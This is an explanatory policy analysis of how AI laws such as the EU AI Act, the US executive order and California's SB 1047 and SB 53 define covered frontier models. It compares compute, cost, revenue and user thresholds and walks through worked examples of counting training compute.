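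Companies had to report to the government under the order, but few could have applied this standard with confidence. The order therefore required the Department of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the department did so, a temporary rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

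A model could meet one of the two definitions and not the other. A general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would have met the definition in words but fallen below the placeholder threshold, so its developer would have had nothing to report. A harmless model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have been reportable. The order left no room to argue about either result, because the threshold alone determined who had to report. The order relied on the agency to replace the placeholder with something better, which is Hart's technique of delegation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

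California's legislature tried a different combination of rule and standard in SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The second test would have covered efficient models that fell below the threshold. Critics objected that the bill would stifle innovation, and the legislature removed the second test over several rounds of amendment.

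### How the EU combines a rule with a standard

The EU AI Act starts with a standard in Article 51, which classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission should evaluate those capabilities with appropriate tools, including indicators and benchmarks. To make the standard workable, the Act adds a rule that presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Unlike the American placeholder, this presumption is rebuttable, and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

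Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer whose advance estimate is above the threshold must give notice without delay and within two weeks. In the notice, the developer states the amount to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how it made the estimate. A developer with a lower estimate must keep monitoring whether its total will pass the threshold. Suppose a company plans for 8 × 10^24 operations in March and sends no notice. In June it decides on extra training that will bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The two weeks start on the day it knows the total will pass the threshold, even if the extra training hasn't started.

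With its notice, the developer may try to rebut the presumption under Article 52 by arguing that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The usual way is to show that the model won't match the most advanced ones. The developer bears the burden of producing evidence. It should supply actual or forecast benchmark results and is strongly advised to add details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. The Commission asks whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a developer has a better chance with a model at 1.1 × 10^25 than with one at 8 × 10^25.

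A rebuttal is harder to make before training, when the developer has only forecasts to offer. Filing one doesn't suspend any duties, so the developer must comply while the Commission decides. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission sends the developer a draft decision and hears its reply. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must then notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if its information turns out to have been seriously wrong.

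The Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a rebuttal, which makes the rule easier to apply. If planned safeguards counted, the Commission would have to judge whether they were adequate, the hardest question in the system, just to decide whether a developer was covered. It would often have to make that judgment before the model existed.

**Designating models below the threshold.** The Commission can place a model with less compute in the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for the decision, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, benchmark performance and the number of users. The developer's duties begin when it learns of the decision.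 After six months, the developer can request a reassessment if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

The Commission can designate a model whose developer stops at 9.9 × 10^24 floating-point operations to stay under the threshold, but only if it finds out about the model. Under the guidelines' interpretation of the Act, a developer has to notify the Commission only if its model exceeds the compute threshold or results from a sufficiently large modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A new model that matches the most capable models with less compute legally belongs to the systemic-risk class from the start, but its developer doesn't have to report it, so applying the open standard depends on officials and experts noticing the model.

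The guidelines describe reassessment for designated models but set out no such procedure for a model that entered the class through its compute and later fell behind newer models. A provider can argue for an exemption when its model first enters the class, but it isn't clear what happens if the model only comes to merit one later.

It is unclear whether, by December 2026, any developer had rebutted the presumption or the Commission had designated any model below the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* require developers to send notifications and requests for reassessment through a confidential channel, so outsiders may never hear of an unsuccessful attempt. Only the Commission and the developer involved learn from a confidential decision. This weakens one of the main arguments for a hybrid, which is that published decisions would gradually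 turn the standard into something more like a rule, as court precedents do, and show later developers what evidence succeeds.

### A checklist for drafters

A drafter should ask these questions about each requirement separately, because the same law may need a rule for coverage and a standard for safeguards.

| Question | Fixed rule | Open standard | Rule that opens into a standard |
|---|---|---|---|
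| How many people must apply the test? | Many | Few | Many, though few will contest the result |
| Does one measurable fact settle the matter? | Nearly always | Rarely | Usually, with exceptions that matter |
| Is it clear what behaviour reduces the risk? | Yes | Not yet | In ordinary cases |
| Will the answer stay right long enough to repay the cost of writing it? | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if someone can revise it |
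| What happens if the test gives a wrong answer? | Little harm, or harm that is easy to correct | Serious harm, which a reviewer can prevent before release | Serious harm in a few cases, which a reviewer can find |
| Can a regulator judge individual cases well? | No, or only at great cost | Yes, with access to the evidence | Yes, if there are only a few |
| Example | A deadline for reporting an incident | A duty to keep safeguards adequate | The EU's systemic-risk class |

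## Choosing what to measure: compute, cost, revenue, users or capability

To write a fixed rule for which AI developers a law covers, lawmakers need to choose a quantity to measure. It can be the size of a model, the computation or money used to develop it, the developer's wealth, the number of users or the model's test results. None of these quantities directly measures danger, and each covers a different group of developers.

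### What a good proxy has to do

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, look for six features in a measure:

- It rises with the risk.
- Developers know it before they release the model, and ideally before they train it.
- It is cheap to measure.
- Outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets.
- Developers can't easily lower it while keeping the model's capabilities.
- It is low for small firms, so the law spares them.

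Few measures have all six, because those closest to the risk tend to be slow and expensive to assess. Timing also limits what the law can require. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, points out that a law can hardly require a precaution before anyone can tell whether the law applies. For example, a law that applies only once a model has many users can't make the developer protect the model from theft during training.

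The first five rows of the table give Heim and Koessler's ratings. They did not rate training cost, revenue or research spending, so the last three rows apply their scale more roughly.

| Measure | Tracks risk | Known before training | Cheap to measure | Outsiders can check it | Hard to game | Spares small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | Yes | High | High | High | High |
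| Number of parameters | Low to medium | Yes | High | High | Medium | Medium to high |
| Amount and quality of training data | Medium | Yes | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Measured capability | Medium to high | No, but before release | Medium | Medium | Low to medium | Medium to high |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | No, and only sometimes before release | High | Medium | High | Medium |
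| Training cost | Low to medium | Yes | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Company revenue | Low | Yes | High | High | Medium to high | High |
| Research spending | Low to medium | Yes | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |

Measuring parameters or training data as well as compute adds little, because increasing either one also increases the number of operations needed to train a model. Developers can also remove parameters after training with little loss of capability. Training cost tracks risk less well than compute does, because the same model gets cheaper to train each year without becoming less dangerous. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. Revenue is easy to check in audited accounts, but a company may build harmless or dangerous models whether or not it is profitable.

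Several of compute's ratings now look too high. In 2024, training after a model's main run usually took about 1 percent as much compute as the run itself, and Heim and Koessler recommended leaving it out of the count. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 industry observers put this later training at 10 to 20 percent of the total. Many expected the share to grow, which makes the choice of what to count more important.

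Compute-based rules are also easier to avoid than they were. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how developers can use distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, to produce similar capabilities with much less compute. Models can also become more capable by computing for longer before they answer, and a count of training operations doesn't include that computation. The case for measuring compute depends on regulators being able to predict roughly what a training run will produce. Caputo (2025) warns of serious consequences for compute-based rules if larger training runs stop driving progress. Heim and Koessler expected any such change to be gradual and advised regulators to add other measures as it happened.

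Officials can also act without publishing a measure. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from an American advocacy group, reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. Criteria that developers don't know are harder to game, but also impossible to plan for.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is only loosely linked to risk, so they would use it only to identify models that deserve a closer look. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine most of the safeguards. The law could require a few precautions from the start, such as strong security, but the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

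Other regulators work this way. Heim and Koessler cite the US Environmental Protection Agency. In its ecological risk assessments, the agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site more thoroughly only after this check.

Suppose, with invented figures, that developers release 1,000 general-purpose models a year and that a thorough test for dangerous capabilities costs $500,000. Testing every model would cost $500 million, while testing only the 30 above a compute threshold would cost $15 million. The saving is worthwhile only if the other 970 models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

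Defenders of compute thresholds think this is likely because they expect new dangers to appear first in the most advanced models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* concedes that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones, but argues that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) concludes that the current thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. Hooker at the time headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that builds language models, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* presents the argument to policymakers. Better data and training methods increasingly substitute for compute, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Researchers are also bad at predicting which abilities will appear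 at which scale. Hooker finds no clear justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over any other number, and notes that models far below both already produce toxic text and leak private data. Hooker would replace the fixed number with a threshold that changes with each year's models, and combine several measures into a risk index.

Governor Newsom (2024) raised a related objection in his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, warning that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or worse. He also complained that the bill ignored how people use a model. It would have applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

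Heim and Koessler agree with critics of compute thresholds that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, and they expect regulators to revise the thresholds. The main factual disagreement is about where dangerous capabilities will first appear. Most of Hooker's examples are of small models overtaking larger ones from earlier years. They show that a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models, but a threshold meant to catch new dangers only has to cover the best current models. OpenAI's o1-mini is a harder case for this argument because it beat many leading models at coding and mathematics in 2024 and, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, almost certainly used too little compute for SB 1047 to cover it. But OpenAI released it alongside the larger o1, so a regulator examining the larger model would have had some warning.

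Heim and Koessler also disagree with Hooker about which harms matter, and better measurements of compute wouldn't settle that. Heim and Koessler focus on large-scale harm from general-purpose models and would leave discrimination in hiring and breaches of privacy to other laws. Hooker wants governments to explain why they are concentrating scarce staff on future risks when models already in use cause harm.

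Compute is good enough for deciding who must notify a regulator and test a model, because a mistaken notification does little harm. It is a poor basis for choosing safeguards, and being below the threshold is no evidence that a model is safe. Newsom evidently did not reject compute entirely, since he signed SB 53 a year later with the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

### Regulating companies instead of models

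Ball and Ramakrishnan would aim regulation mainly at developers instead of models. Developers now combine several models with other software, and a hundred small models working together may be as dangerous as one large model even if none reaches a compute threshold. Developers also keep modifying their models, so it is hard to say when an old model becomes a new one.

A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage an AI company's safety systems, and neither danger comes from the features of a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the company's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. American law regulates drugs largely one product at a time, which makes sense because a pill already on the market rarely becomes more dangerous because of its maker's later actions.

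Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The developer might have to disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities in any of its systems, and what tests it had run. Nobody would need to decide whether a particular update counted as a new model.

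A spending threshold also avoids discouraging developers from looking for dangerous capabilities, which a law would do if it applied only to developers that had found one. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider that disincentive especially harmful because the public relies on large developers for much of what it knows about the risks. A compute threshold has a milder incentive problem. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an earlier article by Ball, argues that it gives developers one more reason to use less compute. Heim and Koessler regard such efficiency gains as normal progress, not evasion, but the gains still take models out of the law's reach.

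Companies might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. They admit they have no very good answer if many smaller developers behind the frontier become able to build dangerous models, though they think the leading companies would still need special attention.

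The gap could matter sooner if a laboratory matched the best models while spending $300 million a year, because the sample law would not cover it at all. The $1 billion figure is also ambiguous, because someone has to decide which salaries, chips and experiments count as advanced AI research. Accountants have more practice classifying such spending than regulators have counting training operations, but companies would still dispute the classifications.

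Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a compromise in which one model above 10^26 operations brings the whole company under the law. They see this as a sensible intermediate step, although it keeps some of the weaknesses of a compute threshold.

### Counting users

The EU AI Act lets the Commission consider how widely a model is used when deciding whether to designate it as a systemic risk, even if it falls below the compute threshold. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market because of its reach if it has been made available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of registered end users is a separate criterion. Reaching 10,000 business users does not automatically put a model in the systemic-risk class, because the Commission must still weigh this alongside the other criteria.

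Reach matters most for harms that are small for each user but large in total. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it. One conversation changes little, but millions could influence public debate, even if the model isn't especially capable. Röttger and colleagues expect such harms to be less severe than those from the most advanced capabilities, but think they are almost certainly happening already. These harms are hard to fit into the Act's definition of systemic risk because it requires a risk specific to high-impact capabilities.

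The study defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. It leaves out people who merely read an article that a model wrote, since almost every internet user would then count. Companies that offer access to models would measure reach as follows:

1. Each company counts the registered users who send a particular model more than a set number of requests in a month.
2. If users don't have to register, the company counts internet addresses instead.
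3. The company separately counts customers who connect their own software to the model.
4. The regulator adds up the figures for each model across all the companies that offer it.

A customer in the third step may run an app with a million users of its own, so that customer would have to report them. Röttger and colleagues accept that this counts some people twice but expect the effect to be negligible. They reject download figures because these don't show how many people use a model, and surveys because most people don't know which version they are using.

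They suggest that only companies with at least some thousands of users should report, and that reach should count towards systemic risk only when a model has millions of users. The Annex XIII figure is far from this because it counts business users. A supplier with 12,000 business customers and three users at each would exceed it with only 36,000 people, while a free chatbot with five million users might not if few of them were businesses.

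A user count also comes too late to prevent some of the worst dangers. A criminal needs only one copy of a model to misuse it, and a thief may steal it before it has any users. Heim and Koessler therefore suggest combining users with compute, so that the law also covers the most widely used models.

### How the American definitions changed

California's SB 1047 kept a threshold of 10^26 operations throughout, but amendments greatly changed which models it would have covered. The May 2024 version also had a capability test, which would have covered efficient models below the threshold. The final version replaced that test with a cost floor, so it covered only models that exceeded the threshold and cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud-computing prices. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the floor guarded against covering too many models by excluding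 those that were cheap to train.

Whether the cost floor would have made an immediate difference depends on which estimate of training cost is right. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says that training with more than 10^26 operations then cost over $100 million, so the floor initially excluded no models. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, using what they call a rather optimistic assumption about rental prices. At that price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so models trained with between 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^26 operations would have been exempt. The bill let developers make their own estimate, provided it was reasonable.

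The $100 million floor would have exempted larger models each year as the price of compute fell. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million at first and the price halves every 2.1 years, they cost about $27 million after four years. The floor would then exempt models trained with up to about 3.7 × 10^26 operations. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature had the power to change the dollar figure.

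SB 53 dropped the cost floor and added a test of company size. Any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, the developer must also publish a safety framework and summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. Four hypothetical models show the difference, assuming the compute threshold stays at 10^26.

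| Model and developer | SB 1047, May 2024 | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 operations for $150 million; revenue of $5 billion | Covered | Covered | Full duties |
| 5 × 10^25 operations, but as capable as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26; revenue of $5 billion | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^26 operations for $60 million, after prices fall; revenue of $50 million | Covered | Not covered | Lighter duties |
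| 5 × 10^26 operations for $400 million; no revenue yet | Covered | Covered | Lighter duties |

The last row shows the biggest weakness of a revenue test. A new company can raise enough money from investors to train one of the world's most capable models long before it has customers. Low revenue may mean that a company will struggle with paperwork, but it doesn't make the company's model any safer.

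New York's legislature originally passed a RAISE Act closer to the final SB 1047, with both a 10^26 threshold and a $100 million floor on compute costs. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for them cost more than $5 million. In March 2026, New York switched to California's wording, which has no separate test for distilled models. The company in the table with no revenue would have been a large developer under the original text but isn't one under California's. The original text would not have covered a company with $600 million in revenue that trained a model above the threshold for $60 million, but that company now faces the full duties.

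Illinois's SB 315 builds on the California approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires audits, which raise the cost of being covered by the law, so a developer near a threshold has more reason to dispute the measurement.

The Center for Data Innovation fears that legal definitions of frontier models will diverge further. It wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks the laws address. Such a definition would correspond to those risks more closely than compute or revenue does, but developers couldn't be confident before training whether a model would meet it.

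## Counting training compute

A compute threshold is useful only if two developers who train the same model would get roughly the same number. An annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines explains how to count. A developer decides which computation to include, estimates the amount from either its hardware or the model's design, and records its method, assumptions and uncertainties. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

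### Two ways to estimate a training run

The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U the utilisation, which is the share of that peak the chips reach. Utilisation is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a typical range of 20 to 60 percent for language models.

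The architecture-based method starts from the model itself. For many language models, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, counting repeats.

The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. Running the token forward through the model to make a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The software then passes the prediction error back through the model's layers and calculates how each parameter should change. Each of these two backward steps takes another two operations per parameter, bringing the total to 6. A model that is only producing text skips the backward steps and needs about 2 operations per parameter per token.

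Take an invented model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose the developer has 16,000 chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second each and expects 40 percent utilisation. Together the chips perform about 6.3 × 10^18 operations per second, so the run should take about 5.7 million seconds, or 66 days. If the run takes 66 days at that utilisation, the hardware formula also gives 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

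The two results agree here because the example uses the first to work out the training time. With real records they often differ, and utilisation is one likely reason. If the developer knew only that 16,000 chips had run for 66 days, the typical range of utilisation would put the total between 1.8 × 10^25 and 5.4 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 pairs of estimates.

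The short formula suits only dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters. If the invented model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time, training would take about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of the dense figure and well below the EU threshold. The draft version, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), defined P as the parameters active in each pass. The final version defines P as all parameters but restricts the formula to dense models. Developers of other models have to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which should give much the same answer as the draft.

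### What belongs in the total

In general, the Commission wants developers to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The table shows how this applies to specific activities.

| Computation | Counted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | It directly changes the model's parameters |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public | Yes, including discarded samples | The developer had to generate all the samples to find the ones it kept |
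| Earlier training of parameters that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes | The model inherits the results of that training |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | It may be impossible to tell apart from other public data |
| Evaluations and attempts to break the model's safeguards | No | They measure the model without improving it |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | They help only through what people learn from them |
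| Training the parent model in distillation | No | Nobody can say how much of that computation benefits the new model |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers | No | The same problem of attribution arises |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No | It repeats work without teaching the model anything more |

The Commission doesn't explain every entry. The reason given for parent and auxiliary models comes from Erben and colleagues, who found no reliable way to express the benefit of another model's help as a number of operations. The reasons for merged parameters and repeated calculations follow from the general rule.

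Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. Suppose that 1 trillion of the invented model's 15 trillion training tokens are synthetic, and that another 400-billion-parameter model wrote 10 trillion tokens to produce them. The developer discarded the other 9 trillion. Writing them all took

2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP,

which raises the total from 3.6 × 10^25 to 4.4 × 10^25. Without the discarded samples, the increase would have been only 8 × 10^23.

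Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data matters little for a model already far above the threshold, but it can push a smaller one over. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, needs 9 × 10^24 operations for training. Generating the synthetic data brings the total to 1.7 × 10^25. Oddly, the wording also seems to let the developer publish the synthetic data and argue that generating it no longer counts.

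Erben and colleagues would have left most synthetic data out of the count, because a developer can reuse it to train other models, much like text written by people. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with the Act's preamble, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. They would still have counted data that is useful only to the model in training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 540 times as many operations as training on it afterwards, so counting only the training step would have left out nearly all of the compute.

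Erben and colleagues also disagree with the Commission about how to count combined models. If a developer separately trains five models with 3 × 10^24 operations each and builds one mixture of experts from them, the Commission's rule counts 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the five, because combining models doesn't usually create new abilities. They admit that a developer could use this approach to hide computation. The Commission's rule is safer in that respect, but it will sometimes put a combined model above the threshold when it is little better than its parts.

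### The 30 percent margin

The Commission lets developers use any method they judge to stay within its 30 percent margin of error, because precise estimates are difficult before training is complete. The consultation draft was stricter about simplifications and presumed them valid only if they changed the result by less than 5 percent.

The estimate for the 100-billion-parameter model without synthetic data is 9 × 10^24, so the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. A model is safely on one side only if its estimate is below about 7.7 × 10^24 or above about 1.43 × 10^25. The margin doesn't change the threshold, so a developer whose estimate falls between those figures can meet the Commission's standard of accuracy and still be wrong about whether its model exceeds the threshold.

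The developer's choice of method can also determine whether a model exceeds the threshold. If hardware records for the same model gave a figure 1.4 times as high, or 1.26 × 10^25, the model would be above the threshold by one method and below it by the other. Erben and colleagues recommended requiring both estimates and using their geometric mean, the square root of their product. Here that would be about 1.06 × 10^25, just above the threshold. This would have made it harder for developers to pick the method that gave the more convenient answer, but the Commission did not adopt it.

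### Numerical precision

Chips can store a number in 32 bits, 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer. Halving the number of bits makes each number less precise but typically doubles the chip's speed. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

The best argument for counting operations equally, whatever their precision, is that precision has little effect on what the model learns. Erben and colleagues report that, for the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only slightly better than one trained with 16-bit numbers. If a 16-bit operation counted as half, developers could halve their totals by switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and still build almost equally capable models.

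Counting operations equally at every precision weakens the link between compute and cost. With 8-bit numbers and the same utilisation, the 400-billion-parameter model would take about 33 days to train on the 16,000 chips instead of 66, but its total would still be 3.6 × 10^25 operations. A fixed threshold therefore becomes cheaper to reach as developers move to lower precision, so it covers developers with smaller budgets.

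Equal counting can also cause errors in the hardware formula, because a chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Someone who entered 33 days but kept the 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second would get 1.8 × 10^25 operations, half the correct figure. The draft included an instruction for developers to adjust the peak speed when they used several number formats, but the final text mentions only different types of chip.

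The rule is hardest to apply at very low precision. BitNet, an experimental design, replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations on one-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues estimate that this could reduce the 6 in the formula to as little as 0.16, which would cut the invented model's total from 3.6 × 10^25 to 9.6 × 10^23. But they derived 0.16 from the energy each operation uses, so operations that use less energy count for less. Equal counting is supposed to prevent this. It is also unclear whether these one-bit operations count as floating-point operations.

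### California's count

California's SB 53 avoids part of this problem because its threshold of 10^26 covers both integer (whole-number) and floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training with rewards for good answers) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for later reinforcement learning would have a total of 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

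The EU method also includes later training, so it gives the same total. The two methods could differ on synthetic data, which SB 53's definition does not mention. If a developer spent 9.5 × 10^25 operations on training and 10^25 on generating private synthetic data, the EU total would be 1.05 × 10^26. The SB 53 total depends on whether generating data is part of the "training run". SB 53 also has no list of exclusions and no margin of error, so developers near the threshold have less guidance in California than in the EU.

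### The lower line for general-purpose models

The EU also uses compute to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Developers of these models have lighter duties, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. The Commission's indicative criterion is that a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate either language, as text or speech, or images or video from text. For this threshold, developers count only the computation that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. They can leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data unless they are checking whether the model poses systemic risk.

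The figure comes from the Act's preamble, which treats a model as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data. By the short formula, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP when trained on about 17 trillion tokens.

The draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, which such a model would reach after only 1.7 trillion tokens. It based this on four models that had used between 3 × 10^21 and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission later decided that several of its examples were unrepresentative because universities and other non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research. The final guidelines use eight models, seven of which used between about 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. When the guidelines appeared, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models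 that met the 10^23 threshold and another 126 that might have. In July 2026, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10^23 as the current figure.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the criterion is not absolute. A model above the compute threshold is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks competently, such as sharpening images or reading text aloud. A music generator that sings lyrics meets the criterion because it technically produces language, but it is not general-purpose if music is all it does well. Models that only play chess or predict the weather don't meet the criterion, because they produce none of the listed kinds of output. A model below the threshold can still be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

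Models trained only on computer code are harder to classify. The draft gave such a model as an example of one that might be too narrow to count. The final version drops the example and states that text includes code, so developers of coding models have less reason to expect an exemption.

### Checking a declared figure

Anyone can use the short formula to check a developer's figure if the developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens. Developers often keep these numbers secret, but developers of general-purpose models must normally document their training compute, training time and energy use, and give this information to the AI Office on request. Some open-source models are exempt, but not those that pose systemic risk.

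Erben and colleagues suggest comparing estimates that depend on different facts. A regulator could ask for both the hardware-based and the architecture-based figures, then make a third estimate from electricity use. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model reports using 30 gigawatt-hours, and each chip draws 1.2 kilowatts including its share of cooling. That implies 25 million hours of chip time, or about 3.6 × 10^25 operations at 40 percent utilisation. If each chip drew 1.5 kilowatts instead, the estimate would fall to about 2.8 × 10^25.

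All these inputs come from the developer, who could carefully falsify them so that they agree. Cloud companies are a more independent source, and they already record how many chips a customer rents, how the chips are connected and how long they run. But a developer can split its work among several cloud companies or use its own data centres. Erben and colleagues also note that about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, where EU officials may have no power to demand records. They suggest that developers could volunteer cloud records as evidence of compliance.

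Even perfect hardware records would not determine the legal total, because the Commission excludes some computation based on its purpose and the records show only the amount. The same chips may train the model one week and run a failed experiment the next. Without detailed logs of each job, hardware records give only an upper limit, and a developer can attribute any excess to research that doesn't count.

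Regulators can also look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. The declared figure may be false, or the developer may have found a better training method. Whistleblowers could help distinguish the two cases, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a tool for them.

These checks are better at finding large errors than small ones. Erben and colleagues would treat a tenfold discrepancy between the two estimates as evidence that a developer had broken the rules, but they note that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A developer that used 1.3 × 10^25 operations and declared 9 × 10^24 would probably escape detection unless an employee reported it.

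## Models that a compute count misclassifies

An accurate count of training compute can still put a model in the wrong class. The count works best when a developer builds a language model from scratch in one long training run. It is less informative for models that someone else has retrained, models that learned from a larger model, models trained intensively in reasoning, and models of proteins.

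### Modified models

A company can continue training a finished model, usually on examples from its own field, for far less than the original training cost. The AI Act doesn't specify when the company becomes legally responsible for the result. If every modification made it responsible, a small firm that adapted a model to answer questions about its products would have to produce the same kinds of documents as the model's developer. Exempting all modifications would let a company retrain a model almost completely without taking on any of these obligations.

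Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. A company that retrains this model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations becomes a provider. Because the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the law presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties. A company that uses 4 × 10^24 operations is below the threshold and has none of these duties.

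If the modifier can't be expected to know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

| Original model | Does the modifier know its compute? | Modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk, 3 × 10^25 operations | Yes | 10^25 |
| With systemic risk, 3 × 10^25 operations | No, and can't estimate it | 3.3 × 10^24 |
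| Without systemic risk, 6 × 10^24 operations | Yes | 2 × 10^24 |
| Without systemic risk, 6 × 10^24 operations | No, and can't estimate it | 3.3 × 10^22 |

Not knowing the original figure lowers the threshold by a factor of 3 for the first model and 60 for the second. If two companies each used 5 × 10^24 operations on the first model, only the one that didn't know the figure would become a provider.

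The Commission chose a ratio so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so if a company retrains all the parameters, their number cancels out and the ratio is the number of new tokens divided by the number of original tokens. For a model of any size trained on 15 trillion tokens, a ratio of one third means 5 trillion new tokens.

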